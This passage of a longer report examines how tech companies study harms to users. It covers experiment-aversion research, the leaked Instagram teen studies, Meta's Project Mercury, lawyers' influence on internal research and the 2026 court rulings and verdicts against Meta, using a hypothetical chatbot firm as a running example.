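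There is much less evidence that companies acted on the lesson. In Do Better's interview *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn, a professor at the business school Esade, said that several companies had stopped working with academics on experiments after the backlash. He did not name them or give a number. Large platforms still run many A/B tests and publish very few. But most of those tests concern design details, which companies had little reason to publish even before 2014.

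Meyer's prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it with data. To test it properly, a researcher would need to know how many experiments on users' well-being each company ran before and after June 2014, and what share it published. Only the companies know how many they ran. Without that number, a drop in published experiments could mean that companies hid more of them or that they ran fewer. Companies could also have moved to safer subjects while publishing as many papers as before. The timing of a change would not identify its cause, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, gave the company another reason for caution. Lawsuits may also explain why later Facebook studies stopped before publication. Facebook did continue to publish some research, including its experiments around the 2020 election.

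### Whether people dislike experiments as such

Meyer also suspected that the outcry arose because people object to a comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everybody, and she and others then tested this explanation. In one of her examples, Pearson Education gave students at different schools different versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. The company faced public criticism for the test, though nobody seems to have complained about the earlier software, which had no messages. Students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems.

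In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Participants gave an average of 3.93 when the director printed the list on doctors' badges and 4.35 when he put it on posters, but only 2.74 when he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. Healthcare workers responded much as the public did. Participants also rated the experiment lower than the policies in six of seven other topics, which included genetic testing and driverless cars, though the gap was smaller, averaging 0.44 standard deviations.

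In four of its studies, Meyer's team categorized participants' explanations for their ratings. Among those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, and 24% objected to experimenting on people. Those who read about a policy almost never raised either point, though the policy was just as untested and nobody had agreed to it.

In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) came to the opposite conclusion about companies. In six studies, participants judged either a change in corporate policy or an experiment that tested it. If they accepted every policy in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they objected to one of the policies, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly. In Simonsohn's example, people don't mind an employer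 testing a payment for going to the gym, but they object to a test of a fine for not going because they dislike the fine. He thinks Facebook's mistake was to give people a sadder feed, and that users would have objected even more if everyone had received it.

The same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, argued in a 2019 critique, *Experimentation Aversion*, that Meyer's team had made the wrong comparison. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with dairy and a dessert with peanuts are each unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of those people dislike experiments. One of Meyer's scenarios, about retirement plans, fits this pattern closely. Each plan drew objections from 19.4% of the people who read about it, while the experiment drew objections from 36.8%.

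Experiments should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the least-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment scored 3.48 and the least-liked policy 3.44, showing no sign of aversion to experiments. They excluded the hospital checklist scenario because they thought the description of the experiment made the director look negligent, and a scenario about blood pressure drugs because they thought it made the doctor look unsure of himself.

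Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment, which removed the need for estimated pairs. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. These included genetic testing and retirement plans, where the reanalysis had found no aversion. In the fifth, on driverless cars, they preferred the experiment to the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. The experiment was ranked worst of the three options by 44% of people, but best by 37%.

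The dispute resumed in 2023, this time over whether the effect appears outside the original scenarios. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported work with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis of Aarhus University. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they ran seven online studies about medical settings with participants from several Western countries. An exact repeat of one of Meyer's studies gave the same result. In the other six, they changed the wording and offered more ways to respond, and the general aversion disappeared.

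Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the six studies had changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. Participants rated several hospitals instead of one doctor's decision, used six scales instead of one, and read about the past instead of the present. The long descriptions might also have made people inattentive, and some of the six scales did show aversion. These are fair criticisms of the claim that experiment aversion is not robust. But if the effect can vanish when researchers describe the same kind of decision differently, a company can't assume that its own users will show it.

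Participants in all these studies gave opinions about imaginary cases. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, also offered a real choice. A German programme was helping low-income households replace old refrigerators, and the researchers asked members of the public how it should approach 200 households. The options included a letter, a reminder inside the appliance, and an experiment that assigned households to one or the other at random. The experiment was the most morally appropriate option according to 39% of participants, while 61% said they would choose it. In a separate group whose votes could decide what happened to the households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts.

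People may therefore disapprove of an experiment and still want it to go ahead because they value what it will reveal. Participants in the real vote could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them another reason to want the information. They were choosing for other people's households, whereas a chatbot user who learns of a trial may be one of its subjects and may feel differently.

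### What to expect from announcing a trial

Both sides of the dispute would expect trouble if users dislike one of the versions. Simonsohn advises companies to survey users about each version separately before the test, and then to be open about running it. He predicts that users will be completely happy with the test if both versions are acceptable. The results of Heck and colleagues suggest that this is too optimistic, since between 16% and 27% of people in each scenario objected to the experiment but to neither version. None of their scenarios involved a chatbot or a social platform, and telling a researcher that something is inappropriate takes less effort than complaining or cancelling a subscription. But if a company has 10 million users, complaints from a small share of them could be enough to attract press coverage.

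Asking for consent should help, because lack of consent was among the most common complaints both in Meyer's studies and in the comments on Facebook's experiment. OpenAI asked for consent in its trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But volunteers differ from other users. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join one and more likely to drop out, so the results may not hold for them. How a company describes a trial may also matter. Heck's team suggests presenting it as an alternative to giving everyone something untested, which is often what would happen without the trial.

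A trial that looks for harm is harder to announce than a test of two layouts. If Finch tells users it is testing whether memory leaves people with nobody to confide in, it gives them a reason to object to the memory feature, and so to any trial that switches it on for half of them. Finch could reduce this problem by switching memory off for volunteers and leaving it on for everyone else. The trial would then remove a suspected cause of harm instead of adding one. A survey that Schechter and Bravo-Lillo conducted soon after the Facebook controversy gives this approach some support. Hallinan and colleagues report that people were more willing to accept a version of the experiment that only added positive posts to the feed. But Finch can switch memory off only for volunteers who already have it, so any harm may have begun before the trial starts.

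## The leaked Instagram studies on teenagers

Facebook lost trust over published research in 2014 and over unpublished research in 2021. Frances Haugen, a product manager in the division responsible for making the site safer, left the company in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* based a series of articles on them. That September, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that the company's researchers had repeatedly found that Instagram harmed a sizable share of its young users, especially teenage girls.

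A working paper from Harvard's Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' health among Haugen's documents. Most of the dispute concerned two slide decks from late 2019, *Hard Life Moments* and *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive*. Facebook later released both, with its own comments beside the slides.

### One in three teenage girls

*Hard Life Moments* covers a survey of 22,410 Instagram users of all ages in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021). The comments in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* describe the procedure. The researchers asked each person about six difficult experiences, chosen at random from a list of 22 that included loneliness, money worries and dissatisfaction with one's body. Each person said whether they had had each experience in the past 30 days, on Instagram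 or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

The researchers titled one slide "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse" and the next "But, We Make Body Image Issues Worse for 1 in 3 Teen Girls". The 1 in 3 figure refers only to girls who had reported a body image problem and then got the follow-up questions, fewer than 150 girls across all six countries.

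Facebook's head of research gave some of the girls' answers in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). In the table, the "worse" figures for body image and suicidal thoughts are what remains after subtracting the other two figures.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
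| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

The girls were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, so the true share who felt worse about their bodies could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. The gap between the number of girls who blamed Instagram and the number who credited it is also small enough to be due to chance.

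The denominator was already unclear in Facebook's internal documents before any journalist saw them. In a March 2020 presentation, researchers wrote that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The figure probably came from the same survey, but a reader would take it to describe teenage girls in general.

### Suicidal thoughts

For the *Deep Dive*, researchers held focus groups with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles, followed up with eight of them by video call, and surveyed teenage users online. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) reports that the survey covered 1,221 people in the United States and 1,282 in the United Kingdom. All were Instagram users with an up-to-date email address on file, so the survey can't be used to compare them with teenagers who don't use Instagram.

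One much-quoted line, "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression", came from the focus groups, for which the researchers had mostly sought out teenagers with low mood, loneliness or poor body image. The researchers described the reaction as unprompted, but according to comments Facebook added, the discussion guide also asked how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

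The figures on suicide came from the survey, which listed twelve feelings, including "feeling like you wanted to kill yourself", and asked people which ones they had had in the past month. Those who ticked any were then asked whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. The slide gave 6% for the United States and 13% for the United Kingdom. Wells and colleagues described these as shares of the teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, but *Research on Instagram and teens*, by the campaign group Fairplay, presented them as shares of all teenagers.

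Facebook says both descriptions are wrong. The researchers had left out everyone who said that none of their problems began on Instagram, which roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 people in the survey said their suicidal thoughts had started on Instagram. If those 16 were between 6% and 13% of the people counted, the slide described about 120 to 270 teenagers.

Facebook preferred to express the 16 as a share of everyone who took the survey, about 0.6%, rounded up to 1%. That is accurate, but most of those teenagers had no suicidal thoughts. Halving the slide's figures gives a rough estimate of the share of teenagers with suicidal thoughts who traced them to Instagram, 3% in the United States and 6% or 7% in the United Kingdom. Both estimates are based on only a few people. Facebook also said that even one such person is too many, and Instagram had about 22 million teenage users a day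 in the United States alone.

### The larger surveys

Facebook released only these two decks. The *Journal* then published them with four other documents, as The Verge reported in *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. Two of those four describe much larger surveys, so the complaint about small samples does not apply to them.

In February 2021 Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing their appearance with others'. According to Fairplay's summary, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or looks. Facebook asked this question whether or not respondents had first reported a problem. But 32% of teenage girls said they felt bad about their appearance independently of Instagram.

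In spring 2020, Facebook's researchers surveyed about 100,000 people in nine countries and matched their answers with records of what each person had seen. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed compared themselves with others more negatively, while those who saw more celebrities in Stories, the posts that vanish after a day, compared themselves less negatively. The researchers thought this was because Stories are less polished.

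### What the studies show about cause

Raychoudhury replied to the *Journal* that the research "did not measure causal relationships" and that slides for internal use highlight the worst results because they are meant to find things to fix. She also objected that the newspaper had not made clear that the one in three were girls with body image issues. The article included that qualification in a clause about the 2019 slide, but it opened its account of the research with the 32% figure, which lacks the qualification. It mentioned only much later that some samples were small and that the researchers were unsure about causes. The word "toxic" in the headline goes beyond the evidence in the decks.

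Facebook's use of the favourable answers has the same weakness. Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had harmed. But to judge reliably whether Instagram eased her loneliness or worsened her body image, a girl would have to know how she would have felt without it. Teenagers who are unhappy with their lives may blame Instagram along with everything else, and those who enjoy it may give it too much credit.

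Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, that it is a problem to use teenagers' own opinions as the only indicator of harm. She said that the large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use were "mostly null", according to Michigan Public (2021). Haidt and Rausch (2026) read the wider evidence very differently, and argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations.

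Girls in different leaked studies describe the same sequence, from idealised pictures to comparison to feeling worse, which gives researchers a plausible mechanism to test. Digital Wellbeing, a site run by the psychologist Paul Marsden, therefore went too far in dismissing the studies as opinion polls that provide no evidence about Instagram's impact. But the girls' accounts don't show how often this sequence occurs, or whether the same girls would have compared themselves with classmates instead.

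Facebook did test one possible cause in an experiment called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Its researchers told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures", although negative comparison fell by about 2%. Hiding likes also cut Instagram's revenue by about 1%. The researchers called launching the feature a judgment call, and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, the press and academics as a reason to do it. Executives expected parents and the press to take the launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. In May 2021 Facebook launched the feature as an option that users had to turn on. The prospect of a better reputation helped a weak remedy reach users, and the lost revenue probably contributed to Facebook weakening it further by making it opt-in.

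Testing hidden likes reveals little about Instagram's overall effect. A deactivation study would reveal more. Facebook began one, called Project Mercury, in 2020, and it came to light through a lawsuit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025).

The leaked studies therefore show only that a substantial minority of girls who already felt bad about their bodies believed Instagram made them feel worse, which is a narrower claim than the headline. Facebook's researchers took this finding seriously enough to keep investigating. It did not prove that Instagram caused harm, but it would have been a good reason to run an experiment on body image.

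### From the article to the Senate

Facebook paused work on Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13, within about two weeks of the article's publication on 14 September 2021. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* attributes the pause to the backlash, but state attorneys general had objected to Instagram Kids months earlier. On 29 September Facebook gave the two decks to Congress and published them, a day before its head of safety, Antigone Davis, was due to appear before a Senate subcommittee.

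Haugen testified to senators in October that Facebook had "repeatedly misled the public" about its research on children's safety, according to Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*. In November a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into whether the company, by then called Meta, had knowingly failed to address harm to young people.

### Changes inside the company

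Meta also changed how its staff shared research. Facebook had long let most employees browse one another's discussions on its internal network, but in October 2021 it made groups working on safety and elections private. The Independent reported that an engineering director told staff leaks were "often taken out of context".

*Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) described further restrictions, based on internal posts and conversations with current and former employees. Senior leaders required another review of safety reports before researchers could share them, even in private groups. Some researchers learned that more managers would have to clear their projects before work began. Ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research conference went through a second review to reduce the risk of leaks. The legal and communications department withdrew two talks, one about how researchers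 can cope with constant bad press. Meta confirmed that it was changing its internal communication and said it remained committed to openness.

Managers also told some researchers to separate conclusions their data could support from opinions. That rule could have improved the 2019 decks, since researchers would have had to specify which girls the figure covered in a title such as "1 in 3 Teen Girls". The rule could also discourage researchers from warning about a problem before they can prove it.

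Employees raised other concerns. One senior engineer warned that people building products already understood too little about safety and would now understand less. Another expected disillusioned colleagues to leak more. Several pointed out that the new access system would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in the division whose members get access automatically.

Whistleblowers later alleged that Meta had put research under much tighter control. Silberling (2025) reported in *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* that four current and former employees told Congress that Meta had changed its policy on researching sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, six weeks after Haugen's leak. Sattizahn said that researchers on these subjects had to submit plans, data and reports to an assigned legal partner at every stage. According to a letter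 from US senators published by Senator Blackburn's office, Meta told researchers not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or concerns about their bodies, the subject of its most damaging leaked slide.

Meta called the allegations a "false narrative" stitched together from a few examples, and said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, called that account untruthful. Heath's reporting from 2021 supports the claim that reviews became stricter soon after the leak, but it does not establish that lawyers blocked studies to avoid learning the results.

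### Why a leak does more damage than publication

Facebook's researchers wrote the 2019 decks for meetings, where they could explain the methods aloud and colleagues could ask questions, but readers of the leaked slides had only the headlines. In a published paper, the researchers would have had to say how many girls answered and who they were. Facebook supplied much of this information afterwards, but by then the explanations looked like excuses. In its comments, the company even called the wording of its own researchers' title "myopic".

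The leak also let readers compare what Facebook knew with what it had said. When Zuckerberg was asked about children's mental health at a congressional hearing in March 2021, he said the research he had seen showed that connecting with others through social apps can have benefits. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in May that the effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". Neither statement contradicts the decks, which contain many favourable answers. But the company had given Zuckerberg a presentation in 2020 that cited the research on harm, and he did not mention that research at the hearing. If Facebook had published the studies, reporters would have asked about them at the time.

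Facebook also appeared to be concealing its research. In August 2021 two senators asked for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages without any of its studies, and explained that it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. Its concern about frankness was reasonable, as the restrictions after the leak showed. But when the *Journal* described the studies a month later, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared Facebook to the tobacco industry. People who learn that a company has withheld one bad result have reason to suspect that it has others.

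One Facebook study allows a rough comparison between publication and leaking, because it seems to have reached the public both ways. In 2020 Cheng, Burke and de Gant published *Country Differences in Social Comparison on Social Media*, which used a survey of 37,729 Facebook users in 18 countries. The leaked documents included a 2019 report with nearly the same title, also covering 18 countries. In 2021 The Wire treated the internal report as a revelation, although the paper had been public for a year. The two don't match exactly, since the report mentions 46 interviews and the paper 39, and a single case can't show how much damage secrecy adds. Facebook might still have faced hearings if it had published its findings on teenage girls.

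### Whether the public would have found out anyway

Besides the paper on social comparison, Facebook had itself disclosed one disappointing result before the leak. Mosseri acknowledged at the launch of Project Daisy that hiding likes did not change much about how users felt. Haugen's defenders would therefore be exaggerating if they argued that the public would have learned nothing without her.

The argument is hard to answer, though, on teenage girls and body image. Facebook had just refused to give the studies to senators, and it released two slide decks only after a newspaper described them. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who met Instagram's staff in January 2020 to discuss teenagers' mental health, said nobody suggested to him that they had internal research showing a problem. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through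 whistleblowers or litigation. A more cautious reading of the slides would have served the public better, but outsiders could not offer one until they had the slides.

TikTok's internal research became public after more than a dozen US attorneys general sued the company in October 2024. Kentucky's lawyers blacked out parts of their complaint so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could recover the text. NPR then reported that the research linked compulsive use to anxiety and to loss of memory, empathy and analytical skills. This evidence was also correlational, and lawyers suing the company had chosen the extracts, so readers had even less context than for Instagram's slides.

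The complaint also described TikTok's counterpart to Project Daisy, a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after an hour. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One of TikTok's measures of the tool's success was whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company. A TikTok spokesman replied that the quotations were misleading and that the documents were outdated and out of context.

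## How lawsuits change what companies study and write down

TikTok's research became public because of a botched redaction, but state lawyers had already obtained it while investigating the company. Once a lawsuit begins, the other side can demand such documents through discovery, including slides, emails and chat messages that employees never expected outsiders to read. Company lawyers prepare for this, which gives them a say over which questions researchers ask and how they word the answers.

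### How a study becomes evidence

In California, a company can be negligent if it fails to warn users of a danger that it knew about or reasonably should have known about. Research that finds harm helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew, especially if the findings are in a dated internal report.

A company's internal report on harm to users can increase the damages it has to pay in a lawsuit. Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of the money that compensates the victim. To get them in California, a plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes consciously disregarding people's safety, which requires being aware of the danger, and the report can be evidence that the company was.

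States can also sue a company for deceiving consumers, and the company's research can become evidence if it contradicts what the company told the public. If Finch had assured parents in June that its memory feature made users less lonely, a state could use Finch's March report to argue that the company knew this was untrue.

Studies sometimes help a company's defence, because a company that found a problem and fixed it can show that it took care. But a lawyer reviewing a proposed study can't know what it will find. The lawyer's job is to limit legal risk, while most of the benefit of a better product goes to other teams and to users. A lawyer with a veto will therefore probably block some studies worth running.

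### What lawyers advise

Much of this advice is routine. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice, two business groups, filed in support of Meta, describes how company lawyers usually warn employees that a court may one day see what they write. The lawyers also look for sentences that present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. An employee who writes "this is negligence", even in private notes, may give the other side a "smoking gun". The groups cite a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

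Some advice to researchers would make their reports more accurate, but other advice makes research harder to find or understand. According to Silberling's report, documents that whistleblowers gave Congress in 2025 allegedly show that Meta suggested researchers involve lawyers in sensitive projects. Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, might then protect what the researchers wrote. Meta also allegedly suggested that researchers write more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant".

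In the formula for Finch, privilege lowers q, the chance that a hidden finding gets out, and vague wording lowers L, the damage if it does. Vague wording may also lower F, the gain from fixing the product, because a manager who reads a vague report may not realise that anything needs fixing.

### Project Mercury

Project Mercury, a deactivation study that Facebook worked on with the survey firm Nielsen in 2019 and 2020, is the subject of the best-known allegation that a company stopped a study because of its results. School districts suing Meta and other platforms obtained records of the study through discovery, and their account became public in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The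 districts allege that Meta then stopped further work, published nothing and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

Some employees disagreed. "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," one wrote, according to Firstpost. Another compared staying silent to what tobacco companies did after learning that cigarettes were harmful. According to Legal Reader, the districts also allege that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew", citing the company's statement to Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. Project Mercury only weakly supports that charge, since the quoted results describe people who gave up Facebook and do not single out girls or Instagram.

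Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company was disappointed with the study's method, not its result, Fast Company reported. He said the method had not overcome "expectation effects", in which people's beliefs about a product change what they report. People who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, which he said showed nothing about the platform's own effect.

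Expectation effects are a problem for deactivation studies. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, so both groups have the same expectations, but people in a deactivation study know whether they have given up Facebook. Someone who has read that social media is harmful may expect a week without it to help, and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Researchers who randomly assign people to quit can conclude that quitting caused the better reports, but they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the absence of Facebook and how much from the expectation.

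Stone went further by suggesting that the improvement had no bearing on Facebook's effects. Suppose that only people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. They may have felt better because they expected to, or because they were right about Facebook, having noticed over the years how it made them feel. A study that cannot separate these explanations doesn't rule out either one.

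Facebook could have reduced the problem by asking the comparison group to give up something else that people expect to benefit from quitting, or by measuring outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as sleep. It could also have recruited volunteers who agreed to use one of several versions of the feed without knowing which. That would have kept expectations equal and avoided the lack of consent that angered people in 2014, but it would have tested the effect of a change to Facebook rather than of Facebook as a whole.

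The weakness does not by itself explain why Meta kept the results private, because researchers often publish deactivation studies that have it. Examples include Zhao and colleagues' study of AI assistants and the experiments that Meta and outside academics ran before the 2020 election, in which people who quit also felt slightly better. Meta's participation in those experiments counts in its favour, since a company determined to avoid such evidence would probably not have taken part.

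The published accounts of the filing do not give Project Mercury's number of participants, the size of the improvements or the margin of error, and the districts' lawyers chose which messages to quote. Meta's motive is also unproven. It may have dropped the pilot because the design could not answer the question, or because it disliked the answer. The internal complaint about the "media narrative" fits both explanations, since news coverage could have created the expectations that worried Stone.

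### Research on children in virtual reality

Project Mercury produced results, but Sattizahn and Savage told senators in September 2025 that Meta's lawyers had intervened in virtual reality research at a much earlier stage, by limiting what researchers could ask.

According to Silberling, Sattizahn said his boss made him delete the recording of an interview in which a teenager told researchers that someone had sexually propositioned the teenager's ten-year-old brother in virtual reality.

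US privacy law restricts what a company may collect from children under 13. For services aimed at a general audience, the law applies once the company actually knows that a user is that young, so a researcher who learns that a ten-year-old is using a headset may create a new legal duty for the company. This gives the company a reason to avoid asking users' ages, even if it has no wish to hide harm.

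Meta denied the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. By that count, Meta did not end all such research, but the figure doesn't include how many proposals lawyers turned down or which questions they removed from the studies they approved. Meta also said that any deletions protected minors' privacy. That defence may apply to the recording, but privacy rules would not have stopped the company from noting, without names, that a family had reported the incident.

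Meta disputes the testimony, which came from former employees with grievances against the company. Stronger evidence that lawyers shaped research on young users comes from a lawsuit in Washington, DC, where a judge read some of the messages.

### Whether lawyers' advice stays secret

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had violated consumer protection law. The District's lawyers noticed that researchers described legal advice in four of the documents Meta handed over. They alerted Meta, which demanded the four documents back as privileged. The District then asked the court to let it keep them.

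Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described four documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of research that showed Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk it posed in lawsuits. The last was about a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give to executives. The messages were dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in federal court.

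Williams rejected two of the District's arguments. One was that Meta had waived attorney-client privilege through its public statements. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet". Williams ruled that a general denial like this does not reveal legal advice, so a company can publicly deny burying research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research secret.

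But Williams accepted an argument based on the crime-fraud exception. Privilege exists so that clients can speak frankly and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. Under the exception, a client loses that privilege by using a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud, or other misconduct that undermines the court process. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta committed any misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

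Courts then disagreed about the same four documents. In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). A week later, a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). That judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider. The research also still existed in versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so nobody had destroyed evidence. Three days later, a state judge in Los Angeles ruled that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

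Meta asked the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's decision through mandamus, an emergency order to a lower court. On 16 July 2026 the judges refused, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision could still be wrong. The District joined a settlement with Meta the following month, so the appeals court may never decide the question in this case.

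Under the Los Angeles ruling, a plaintiff's lawyers may still show a jury the research and point out that the company changed its direction or never published it, but they may not show that a company lawyer recommended this. The federal judge's reasoning works well for a finished study, because a court can compare the versions from before and after the advice. But if a lawyer stops a study before anyone collects data, there is nothing to compare and no evidence to destroy, and the only record of why the company did not do the study is privileged.

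The Chamber and NetChoice warn of the opposite danger, that companies would consult lawyers less, including about whether their plans were lawful, if courts treated advice that makes liability harder to prove as misconduct. Almost any advice about reducing legal risk has that effect to a small degree. Both concerns are reasonable. A court could address them by protecting advice about wording while allowing evidence that a lawyer had prevented a safety study, but the two California decisions do not make that distinction.

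### What the juries decided in March 2026

Two juries considered evidence from inside Meta within a day of each other. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and imposed $375 million in civil penalties, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026). The Act allows up to $5,000 per wilful violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

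The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. According to MSNBC's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark lawsuit*, jurors decided that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her and that the companies had failed to warn users adequately. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta 70% responsible, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

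According to TechDefused, social science research that Meta had paid for was central to both trials because the plaintiffs used it to show what the company knew. The Los Angeles jury heard about Project MYST, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta conducted with the University of Chicago. It found that parents' supervision had little association with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. The finding was awkward for Meta, which often recommended parental controls, though a survey cannot show that such controls don't work.

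Jurors in New Mexico heard from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director. In a 2021 survey he had worked on, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week. The state also had evidence that did not depend on Meta's research, because its investigators had set up accounts in the names of invented children and recorded what adults sent them.

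Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much any one study mattered. In Los Angeles, jurors also heard from K.G.M. and expert witnesses, and saw emails in which employees discussed how to attract young users. Such emails are evidence of intent whether or not the company studied teenagers' mental health.

### Appeals, settlements and later trials

The table shows where the main cases against Meta stand.

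| Case | Outcome | Amount | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict in March 2026 and judge's ruling in August | $375 million, then $567 million | Meta said after the verdict that it would appeal |
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Jury verdict in March 2026 | $6 million, shared with YouTube | The trial judge upheld the verdict and Meta appealed in July |
| First school district case | Settlement in May 2026 | Undisclosed | Other districts' suits continue |
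| 52 attorneys general | Settlement in August 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion | Meta admitted no wrongdoing |
| New Mexico, privacy | Penalty in October 2026 after a jury verdict | $25 billion | Meta expects to win on appeal |

The second New Mexico payment followed a ruling by Judge Bryan Biedscheid that Meta had contributed to a "public nuisance", a harm to the community as a whole. He called Meta's platforms "a significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis, according to *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026). The money will go into a fund to remedy that harm.

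The trial judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta then filed a notice of appeal, leaving its arguments for later filings, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). An appeal court could still decide that federal law protects the design features at issue, which would undermine the legal basis of the verdict.

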